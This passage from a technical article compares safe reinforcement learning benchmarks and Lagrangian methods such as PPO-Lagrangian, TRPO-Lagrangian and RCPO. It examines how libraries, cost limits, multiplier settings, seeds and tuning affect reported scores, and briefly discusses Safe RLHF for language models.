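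Some of the variation comes from the underlying optimizer, because a PPO-Lagrangian agent inherits the strengths and weaknesses of its PPO implementation. The OmniSafe paper compares OmniSafe's ordinary PPO with the versions in two general libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, on the six speed-limited tasks without enforcing the limit. In Swimmer, the average return was 38 with Tianshou, 113 with OmniSafe and 274 with Stable-Baselines3. In Ant, OmniSafe's PPO was the best of the three. According to the paper, Stable-Baselines3 used different parameters for each task, while OmniSafe used one set for all of them.

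PointGoal1 shows how much the choice of version could matter to someone proposing a new algorithm. The OmniSafe figures are its raw scores, divided by its own PPO return and by the limit:

| Version | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: return | TRPO-Lagrangian: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| SafePO | 0.47 | 1.50 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| OmniSafe | 0.51 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

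A new method with a return of 0.6 and a cost exactly at the limit would beat PPO-Lagrangian in a comparison that used SafePO or OmniSafe, but lose to it in one that used OpenAI's code.

SafePO and OmniSafe report closely matching results for TRPO-Lagrangian, but the two benchmarks seem to share some training runs, so their results may not be independent. Dividing OmniSafe's costs for unconstrained PPO by 25 gives SafePO's published figures to the last digit on all six speed-limited tasks. The same is true of TRPO-Lagrangian's cost on Humanoid, which is 2.38 times the limit in both.

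### What RCPO stands for

The name RCPO has moved further from its original meaning than the other two names. OmniSafe's benchmark script groups RCPO with PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian under "naive Lagrange", but the list of algorithms on the same page puts it among the second-order methods, next to TRPO and CPO. Tessler and colleagues originally used A2C and PPO, both first-order methods.

OmniSafe's RCPO probably uses the natural policy gradient as its optimizer. This method, which Sham Kakade published in 2001, moves the policy along TRPO's direction F⁻¹g but does not need TRPO's line search. OmniSafe lists Lagrangian versions of six algorithms, three of them on-policy: TRPO, PPO and the natural policy gradient. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian match the first two, and RCPO is the only remaining member of the "naive Lagrange" group that could match the third.

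SafePO's scores fit the same reading. These are the returns and costs on its Circle tasks, on the same scale as before:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 0.86, 0.93 | 1.67, 1.35 | 1.66, 1.42 |
| CarCircle1 | 0.81, 0.82 | 1.69, 2.77 | 1.70, 3.11 |
| AntCircle1 | 0.79, 2.56 | 0.65, 1.05 | 0.63, 1.04 |
| DoggoCircle1 | 0.77, 0.46 | 0.67, 1.37 | 0.55, 1.32 |
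| RacecarCircle1 | 0.83, 1.90 | 0.80, 2.18 | 0.83, 2.07 |

With the first three robots, RCPO behaves almost exactly like TRPO-Lagrangian and unlike PPO-Lagrangian. If SafePO's RCPO ran on PPO, as RCPO did in the 2018 robot experiments, one would expect it to resemble PPO-Lagrangian instead.

OmniSafe's RCPO probably also uses different critics from the original. The original trained one critic on the penalized reward, whereas OmniSafe's Lagrangian code estimates the reward and cost advantages separately and then combines them. If its RCPO does the same, a table that ranks RCPO below TRPO-Lagrangian compares two closely related second-order optimizers with the same kind of penalty, so it isn't evidence about whether one critic works better than two.

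RCPO's separate guiding penalty also matters less on these benchmarks because Safety-Gymnasium limits a plain sum of costs rather than a quantity such as average torque.

A 2023 paper on clipped-objective policy gradients uses "RCPO" more broadly, as a framework in which it runs both PPO and TRPO. This use is closer to the original template, which fits any actor-critic method, but it means that "RCPO" alone no longer identifies an optimizer. OmniSafe also contains a similarly named algorithm, CRPO, which has no multiplier. It trains on the reward advantage while the agent is within its limit and on the cost advantage when it is not.

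Anyone who cites an RCPO score should state the optimizer, the number of critics and the library. Citations of PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian scores should also state how the multiplier is updated, since FSRL uses PID control under both names, while OmniSafe calls its PID versions CPPOPID and TRPOPID.

### Measured against the alternatives

OmniSafe's benchmark compares the three baselines with algorithms proposed to replace them. Each agent trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25, and the example script uses five random seeds. The table covers the eight navigation tasks, which are levels 1 and 2 of Goal and Button with the Point and Car robots. It gives the average return and cost, and the number of tasks in which the mean cost was within the limit.

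| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 25.8 | 184.1 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.6 | 32.6 | 3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8.0 | 28.7 | 2 |
| RCPO | 5.7 | 33.4 | 2 |
| CPPOPID | 2.2 | 30.2 | 2 |
| TRPOPID | 6.5 | 24.0 | 4 |
| CPO | 7.8 | 40.1 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 5.5 | 33.7 | 1 |
| CUP | 4.1 | 78.6 | 1 |
| P3O | −0.1 | 50.3 | 0 |
| PPO with early termination | 8.8 | 23.8 | 8 |

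FOCOPS first solves the constrained trust-region problem, ignoring what the network can represent, and then moves the network as close as possible to that solution. CUP does something similar with an ordinary first-order optimizer. Neither outperforms TRPO-Lagrangian here. Several OmniSafe developers helped invent CUP, yet it has the highest cost of any constrained method in the table, which is some evidence that the benchmark does not favor its makers' own work.

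Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O, 2022) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed-weight penalty in PPO's objective, which applies only when the predicted cost exceeds the limit. If the weight is large enough, the penalized problem has the same solution as the constrained one, so in theory the weight doesn't need to be adjusted during training. In OmniSafe's runs, P3O got almost no reward on the eight navigation tasks and exceeded the cost limit on all of them. On the speed-limited Ant task, it met the limit, but its reward was 2,637, compared with 3,262 for PPO-Lagrangian.

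The benchmark scores are not enough to show that P3O is a poor algorithm, because its fixed weight has to suit the scale of reward and cost in each task, and the benchmark script does not adjust any algorithm's settings to the task. The same applies to PPO-Lagrangian. According to OmniSafe's own documentation, Lagrangian methods need different settings for different tasks, but the benchmark runs them with default settings throughout. A new algorithm tuned for each task could therefore beat these untuned agents without being a better algorithm.

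Early termination has the best scores in the table, but its episodes stop when the agent has used up its permitted cost. According to a note in the OmniSafe paper, this is why several of the costs are exactly 25.00. A Lagrangian agent has to complete all 1,000 steps, so the comparison is fair only if the agent could safely stop partway through its task, as some robots can but a car in traffic cannot.

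The algorithms differ much less on the speed-limited tasks. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian each meet the limit in five of the six tasks, and RCPO and CPO meet it in all six. On Humanoid, all four have returns between 6,287 and 6,624. Ji and colleagues report the same pattern for SafePO and describe the differences in return on these tasks as negligible. A new method tested only on speed limits will therefore probably do about as well as the baselines, whatever its merits.

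Dividing by PPO's return can also distort averages. In SafePO's PointPush1 results, RCPO's return is 5.30 times that of unconstrained PPO, which presumably never learned to push the box properly. This task alone raises RCPO's average over SafePO's 20 main navigation tasks from 0.55 to 0.78, putting it above TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.64 instead of below.

Recent papers still build on the same optimizers and libraries. *KFCPO* (2025) replaces TRPO's iterative approximation of F⁻¹g with a formula that treats each network layer separately, and it blends the reward and cost gradients according to how close the agent is to its cost limit. The paper tests the method on Safety-Gymnasium with OmniSafe. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) aims to keep PPO's simplicity while earning high final reward and approximately satisfying the constraints, at least once training has converged. PPO-Lagrangian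 is a natural method to compare it with, since it also offers at most approximate constraint satisfaction after convergence.

Testing a new method in the library that supplies the baselines helps because both then share the environment and much of the code, but it doesn't make up for tuning one more carefully than the other.

A leaderboard can make a weak comparison look precise. Wizwand's *Safe Reinforcement Learning on SafetyPointPush2 v0* lists scores from April 2026 for PPO-FAB, a newer method, and four older ones:

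| Method | Mean return | Mean cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.60 | 31.34 | 58.17 |
| PPO | 0.41 | 59.86 | 120.18 |
| TRPO | 0.20 | 106.88 | 216.19 |
| PPO-FAB | −0.07 | 7.70 | 37.51 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −0.77 | 28.22 | 67.21 |

The page ranks the methods by return, which puts PPO-Lagrangian first. With a cost limit of 25, only PPO-FAB would satisfy the limit, and it would rank first under the rule that Ray and colleagues used. Neither ranking means much, because even PPO and TRPO, which ignore cost, have returns close to zero. So none of the agents learned to push the box to its targets, and an agent that hardly moves can easily have a low cost.

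### From robots to language models

Researchers have applied the penalized objective to language models as well as robots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, and PPO then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Josef Dai and colleagues, several of whom also worked on OmniSafe, uses two learned models instead of one. The reward comes from a model trained on which answers people find more helpful, and the cost from a model trained on which they find more harmful.

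The rest of *Safe RLHF* resembles PPO-Lagrangian, treating each answer as an episode. The appeal is the same as for robots, since the designer does not have to guess in advance how much helpfulness to give up for a given reduction in harm. Ji and colleagues cite the paper among studies in which safe reinforcement learning made language models less toxic.

The cost signal in *Safe RLHF* is much less reliable than in Safety Gym, however. Safety Gym's simulator records every collision, so the measured cost is exact for the episodes in the batch, while the cost in *Safe RLHF* is another network's estimate of harm. If that network fails to detect some kind of harmful answer, λ can fall towards zero while the language model keeps producing such answers, and no change to the multiplier rule would help.

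The limit d is also harder to interpret for language models. One argument for constraints is that people can reason about a limit such as 25 unsafe steps per episode. A learned harm score has no such unit, so choosing d is more like choosing a penalty weight than it is for a robot.

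## Effect of cost limits, multipliers and random seeds on the scores

Most of the benchmarks described so far run each algorithm with one cost limit and one set of multiplier settings. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, October 2025) varies the multiplier itself on four navigation tasks. The March 2026 revision, retitled *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including speed-limited ones.

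The revised study trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10. It compared the best fixed value with two ways of adjusting λ during training: the usual update rule, which it calls gradient ascent, and PID control. The study took 2,480 runs, with cost limits of 10 and 25, ten seeds and 35 million steps per run.

### The return-cost frontier

The return-cost frontier gives the highest return any policy can achieve at each level of cost. Suppose the best return in some task is 12 at a cost of 10, 18 at a cost of 25, and 22 at a cost of 50 or more. Between 10 and 25, each extra unit of permitted cost adds 0.4 to the return. Between 25 and 50 it adds 0.16, and beyond 50 it adds nothing.

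The slope of the frontier between return and cost at a given cost limit is the best multiplier, λ*, for that limit. A steep slope means that the agent gives up a lot of return to stay within the limit. Where the frontier is flat, λ* is zero and the limit has no effect on the best policy. The slope depends on the scale of the rewards, so slopes from different tasks are not directly comparable.

In the *CRAX* benchmark (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), unconstrained PPO already stays below the usual cost limit of 25 at the easiest level of two tasks, with costs of 15.0 in Walker Pathway and 20.2 in Humanoid Height. The frontier between reward and cost is therefore flat at that limit. In other tasks, tightening PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

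In the first version of their paper, Spoor and colleagues found nearly straight frontiers between return and cost on all four navigation tasks, at cost limits from 10 to 200. A straight frontier makes a fixed λ very hard to tune because every policy along it has the same penalized return at λ*, as in the delivery robot example. An update rule that responds to measured cost can at least correct a λ that is slightly too low or too high.

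The frontiers no longer looked alike in the revision, which covered eight tasks. Those for PointCircle1, PointButton1 and HopperVelocity each had a different shape. A cost limit of 25 can therefore be a severe test in one task and almost no test in another.

### Fixed, gradient-ascent and PID multipliers

With a cost limit of 10, gradient ascent met the limit on all four navigation tasks, ending at average costs between 7.78 and 9.61, while PID met it on only one. With a limit of 25, gradient ascent ended slightly over the limit on three tasks and PID on one. No update rule performed best across all tasks and limits.

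A benchmark that used only the limit of 25 would have made PID look safer, and one that used only 10 would have favored gradient ascent. Gradient ascent also overcorrected at the lower limit, leaving between 4% and 22% of the permitted cost unused. This reduces return when the best achievable return rises with the permitted cost.

Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, without a derivative term, so their results are weak evidence about PID control in general. In the first version, the proportional and integral gains were both 0.0001, while gradient ascent had a learning rate of 0.035. At an excess cost of 50, the proportional term adds just 0.005 to λ, which is far too little to have a damping effect. The integral term needs 1,000 batches at 50 above the limit to reach 5, so the controller was in effect a very slow version of ordinary gradient ascent.

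The slow gains probably explain its worst result, on PointGoal1, where it never met the limit. Spoor and colleagues mostly tried fixed λ values between 4 and 7.5 on this task, which suggests that it needs a large λ. The table gives the first version's results, averaged over six seeds. "Time over limit" is the share of training after the agent first met the limit in which the cost was above 25.

| Task | Gradient ascent: best return | Gradient ascent: time over limit | PID: best return | PID: time over limit |
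|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| PointGoal1 | 18.76 | 47.3% | – | – |
| PointButton1 | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| PointPush1 | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

If an agent's true cost is exactly at the limit, noise alone puts the measured cost above it about half the time, so a violation rate near 50% can occur even when the agent meets the limit on average. The rate also doesn't distinguish an agent that keeps exceeding the limit by 1 from one that keeps exceeding it by 50.

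The best returns are probably overestimates, because they are the highest returns measured in training while the measured cost was below 25, and picking the maximum of many noisy measurements tends to select lucky ones. Spoor and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a designer can deploy the best network from a run instead of the last one. That is reasonable if the designer then tests the chosen network on new episodes.

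### Is the best fixed multiplier an upper bound?

In the first version, gradient ascent on λ matched the best fixed value on PointCircle1 and PointGoal1 and earned more reward on PointButton1 and PointPush1. In theory, no update rule can beat training at the optimal multiplier λ*. Spoor and colleagues' explanation is that an agent whose λ starts near zero first learns to earn reward and then becomes safer, while an agent with a fixed λ faces the full penalty before it has learned the task.

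This explanation is plausible, but the comparison depends on an uncertain estimate of the best fixed multiplier, λ*. It was estimated by finding where a smoothed curve of cost against λ crosses the limit. If the curve is steep there, a small error in reading it either puts the cost above the limit or makes the agent too cautious. Runs that start with λ = 0 and later hold it at the estimated λ* would help separate the effect of the early penalty from an error in λ*.

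The revision also rescaled gradient norms in every run. If it used the formula of Stooke and colleagues, the rescaling makes the reward and cost gradients equally long. At any point on a smooth frontier where the limit matters, the two gradients also point in the same direction, so they cancel at λ = 1. The policy moves towards higher cost when λ is below 1, because the reward part is always stronger, and towards lower cost when λ is above 1. A fixed λ would then determine which way the policy moves along the frontier but not where it stops, and the final cost would depend on noise, smoothing and the length of training. This follows from the formula and is not a reported finding, but it is a reason not to treat the revision's best fixed λ as the true optimum.

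The conclusions became more cautious between the two versions. The first stressed that automatic multiplier updates can match or even exceed the best result from a fixed multiplier. The revision covered twice as many tasks and a second cost limit, and found that the better update rule depends on the task and the limit.

### A feasible average can hide unsafe runs

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, also found that neither PPO-Lagrangian nor its PID version, CPPOPID, was consistently better. They ran both on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks as baselines for their own method, which adds a correction that is stronger when a change in the policy has little effect on cost. The table shows four of the tasks, with 95% confidence intervals over five seeds and a cost limit of 25.

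| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: cost | CPPOPID: return | CPPOPID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, speed limit | 607 ± 475 | 22.6 ± 7.1 | 1,579 ± 352 | 21.4 ± 2.3 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 1,841 ± 447 | 24.6 ± 3.6 | 2,798 ± 380 | 24.2 ± 0.4 |
| PointGoal | 21.8 ± 2.4 | 22.0 ± 1.6 | 6.4 ± 3.2 | 25.1 ± 3.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 ± 1.7 | 26.8 ± 2.0 | 6.2 ± 2.2 | 24.6 ± 2.7 |

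CPPOPID has the higher return on all five speed-limited tasks, though its lead is tiny on three of them. It has the lower return on all four navigation tasks.

PPO-Lagrangian meets the limit on average in both speed-limited tasks shown, but its intervals extend to about 30 for Hopper and 28 for HalfCheetah. Someone who deploys an agent uses a single trained network, so the spread between runs matters as much as the average. If final costs were normally distributed with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 5, about 42% of runs would exceed the limit of 25, compared with about 16% if the standard deviation were 1.

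Belouadah and colleagues report interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarter of results. This makes comparisons of returns less sensitive to outliers, but for safety the outlier may be the most important result. Suppose five runs end with costs of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 200. The mean of the middle three is 22, well within the limit, while the ordinary mean is 57. A reader could not tell from either mean that four runs were safe and one was very unsafe.

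A method's average cost can also fall on one side of the limit by chance. On the easiest Point Goal task in CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, and FOCOPS earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1. Tomilin and colleagues count only results with a cost below 25 as safe, so PPO-Lagrangian wins this task. With ten seeds, their confidence intervals on Point Goal are about 5% of the mean, or more than 1 unit of cost, so a difference of 0.2 is too small to tell which method is safer.

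### Multiplier settings and ordinary PPO settings

Papers start λ at very different values. SafePO starts at 0.001, while *RECREG* starts its PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian baselines at 10 or 100, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a maximum of 100. At λ = 100, cost has 99% of the weight in the combined advantage, and λ can only fall because it is already at its maximum. With plain gradient steps and a cost 5 below the limit, λ would take 1,800 updates to fall to 10, where cost still has 91% of the weight. A high starting value may therefore make a baseline look safe but poor at the task, and a value near zero may make it look good at the task but slow to become safe.

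The multiplier's learning rate seems to matter less, at least within a moderate range. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with rates of 3, 10 and 30, applied to cost per step. In a 1,000-step episode, a rate of 3 corresponds to 0.003 per unit of episodic cost. On Point Goal, the reward stayed between 34.1 and 34.5 and the cost between 24.5 and 25.0. On Reacher Reach, where a robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding hazards, the highest rate lowered the reward from 56.8 to 40.6 and raised the cost from 24.0 to 28.3.

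An ordinary PPO setting had a much larger effect. On Point Push, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping range ε from 0.3 to 0.1:

| Method | Reward at ε = 0.3 | Reward at ε = 0.1 | Cost at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPO with PID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

With the clipping range at ε = 0.3, the value used in the main benchmark, PPO-Lagrangian scores about half of FOCOPS's 50.3 in the same sweep. At ε = 0.1, it scores higher than 71.2, FOCOPS's best result in any sweep, and the gap between the three PPO-based methods almost disappears. A researcher who saw only the results at ε = 0.3 might attribute P3O's lead to its penalty, even though a better clipping range would have removed that lead.

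The sweep used only three seeds, but the reward rose by a factor of 2.4 to 3.2 in all three methods, which is unlikely to be chance. This increase also supports the earlier suspicion that, in comparisons between libraries, much of the apparent difference between safety methods comes from the underlying optimizer.

### How many seeds are enough?

To measure the effect of random seeds, Tomilin and colleagues trained every baseline 20 times on eight tasks. They calculated the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean, averaged over reward and cost. This percentage fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, then fell only slowly. An interval of ±40% around a mean cost of 24 would run from about 14 to 34, so three seeds are often too few to tell whether an algorithm meets a cost limit of 25.

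Three seeds can also give similar results by chance. This happened with the first few runs on Reacher Reach and Point Push, where the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that a task is easy to measure.

In the same benchmark's Humanoid Height task, the average cost never exceeded the limit during training. PPO-Lagrangian starts with λ = 0 there, so it should behave much like unconstrained PPO, but its average reward over ten seeds was 2,793, compared with 5,230 for PPO. Individual runs may have exceeded the limit and raised λ, but the final average cost of 6.4 makes a lasting penalty unlikely. A gap this large could therefore come from random variation or a difference in the code rather than from the constraint.

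Running more seeds within one batch of experiments may not capture every source of variation. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports that two independent sets of runs on the same racing task gave different results. It recommends that anyone reproducing the work try to match the averages over seeds and their intervals rather than an individual learning curve.

### What a fair comparison would report

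A fair comparison would include several cost limits, chosen after measuring the cost of an unconstrained agent. If that cost is 100, limits of 75, 50 and 25 would trace part of the frontier between reward and cost. Using a limit of 25 for every task is convenient but arbitrary. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) uses that limit even for operations research problems, whose costs have little in common with a robot's collisions. It finds TRPO-Lagrangian among the most stable methods, and testing other limits would show how far that finding extends.

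Each algorithm should get the same budget for tuning its hyperparameters, including the multiplier's initial value and learning rate and the ordinary optimizer settings. Final results should come from new seeds so that a lucky tuning run doesn't inflate them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tuned its Lagrangian baseline more carefully than most, trying several multiplier step sizes and cost limits and keeping the setting with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. Tuning the cost limit d makes sense there because the aim is to minimize violations. When d is a requirement set in advance, it has to be the same for every algorithm.

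For each cost limit, authors should state how many seeds produced a final policy within the limit and how far the worst seed exceeded it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to this standard. For each of ten seeds, it uses ten-episode tests to select one saved network, then evaluates that network on 1,000 more episodes. It reports the averages and the lowest safety rate of any seed. The longer test matters because an average over ten episodes is very noisy.

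The measure of safety should also match what the agent was trained to do. *SB-TRPO* (2025) addresses hard constraints and scores agents by their probability of being safe and their "safe reward". It reports that PPO-Lagrangian often collapses to poor reward, poor safety or both. That is a serious weakness in applications that cannot tolerate violations, but PPO-Lagrangian is trained to limit average cost, not to prevent every violation.

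A comparison should also report cost during training. Tomilin and colleagues average the excess over the limit across the whole run and divide it by the limit, so a score of 0.5 means an average excess of 12.5 when the limit is 25. By this measure, PID control violated the limit less than the ordinary update on every task where either exceeded it. On Humanoid Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O all exceeded the limit during training but met it at the end. The excess has to be calculated separately for each seed so that runs below the limit don't offset runs above it.
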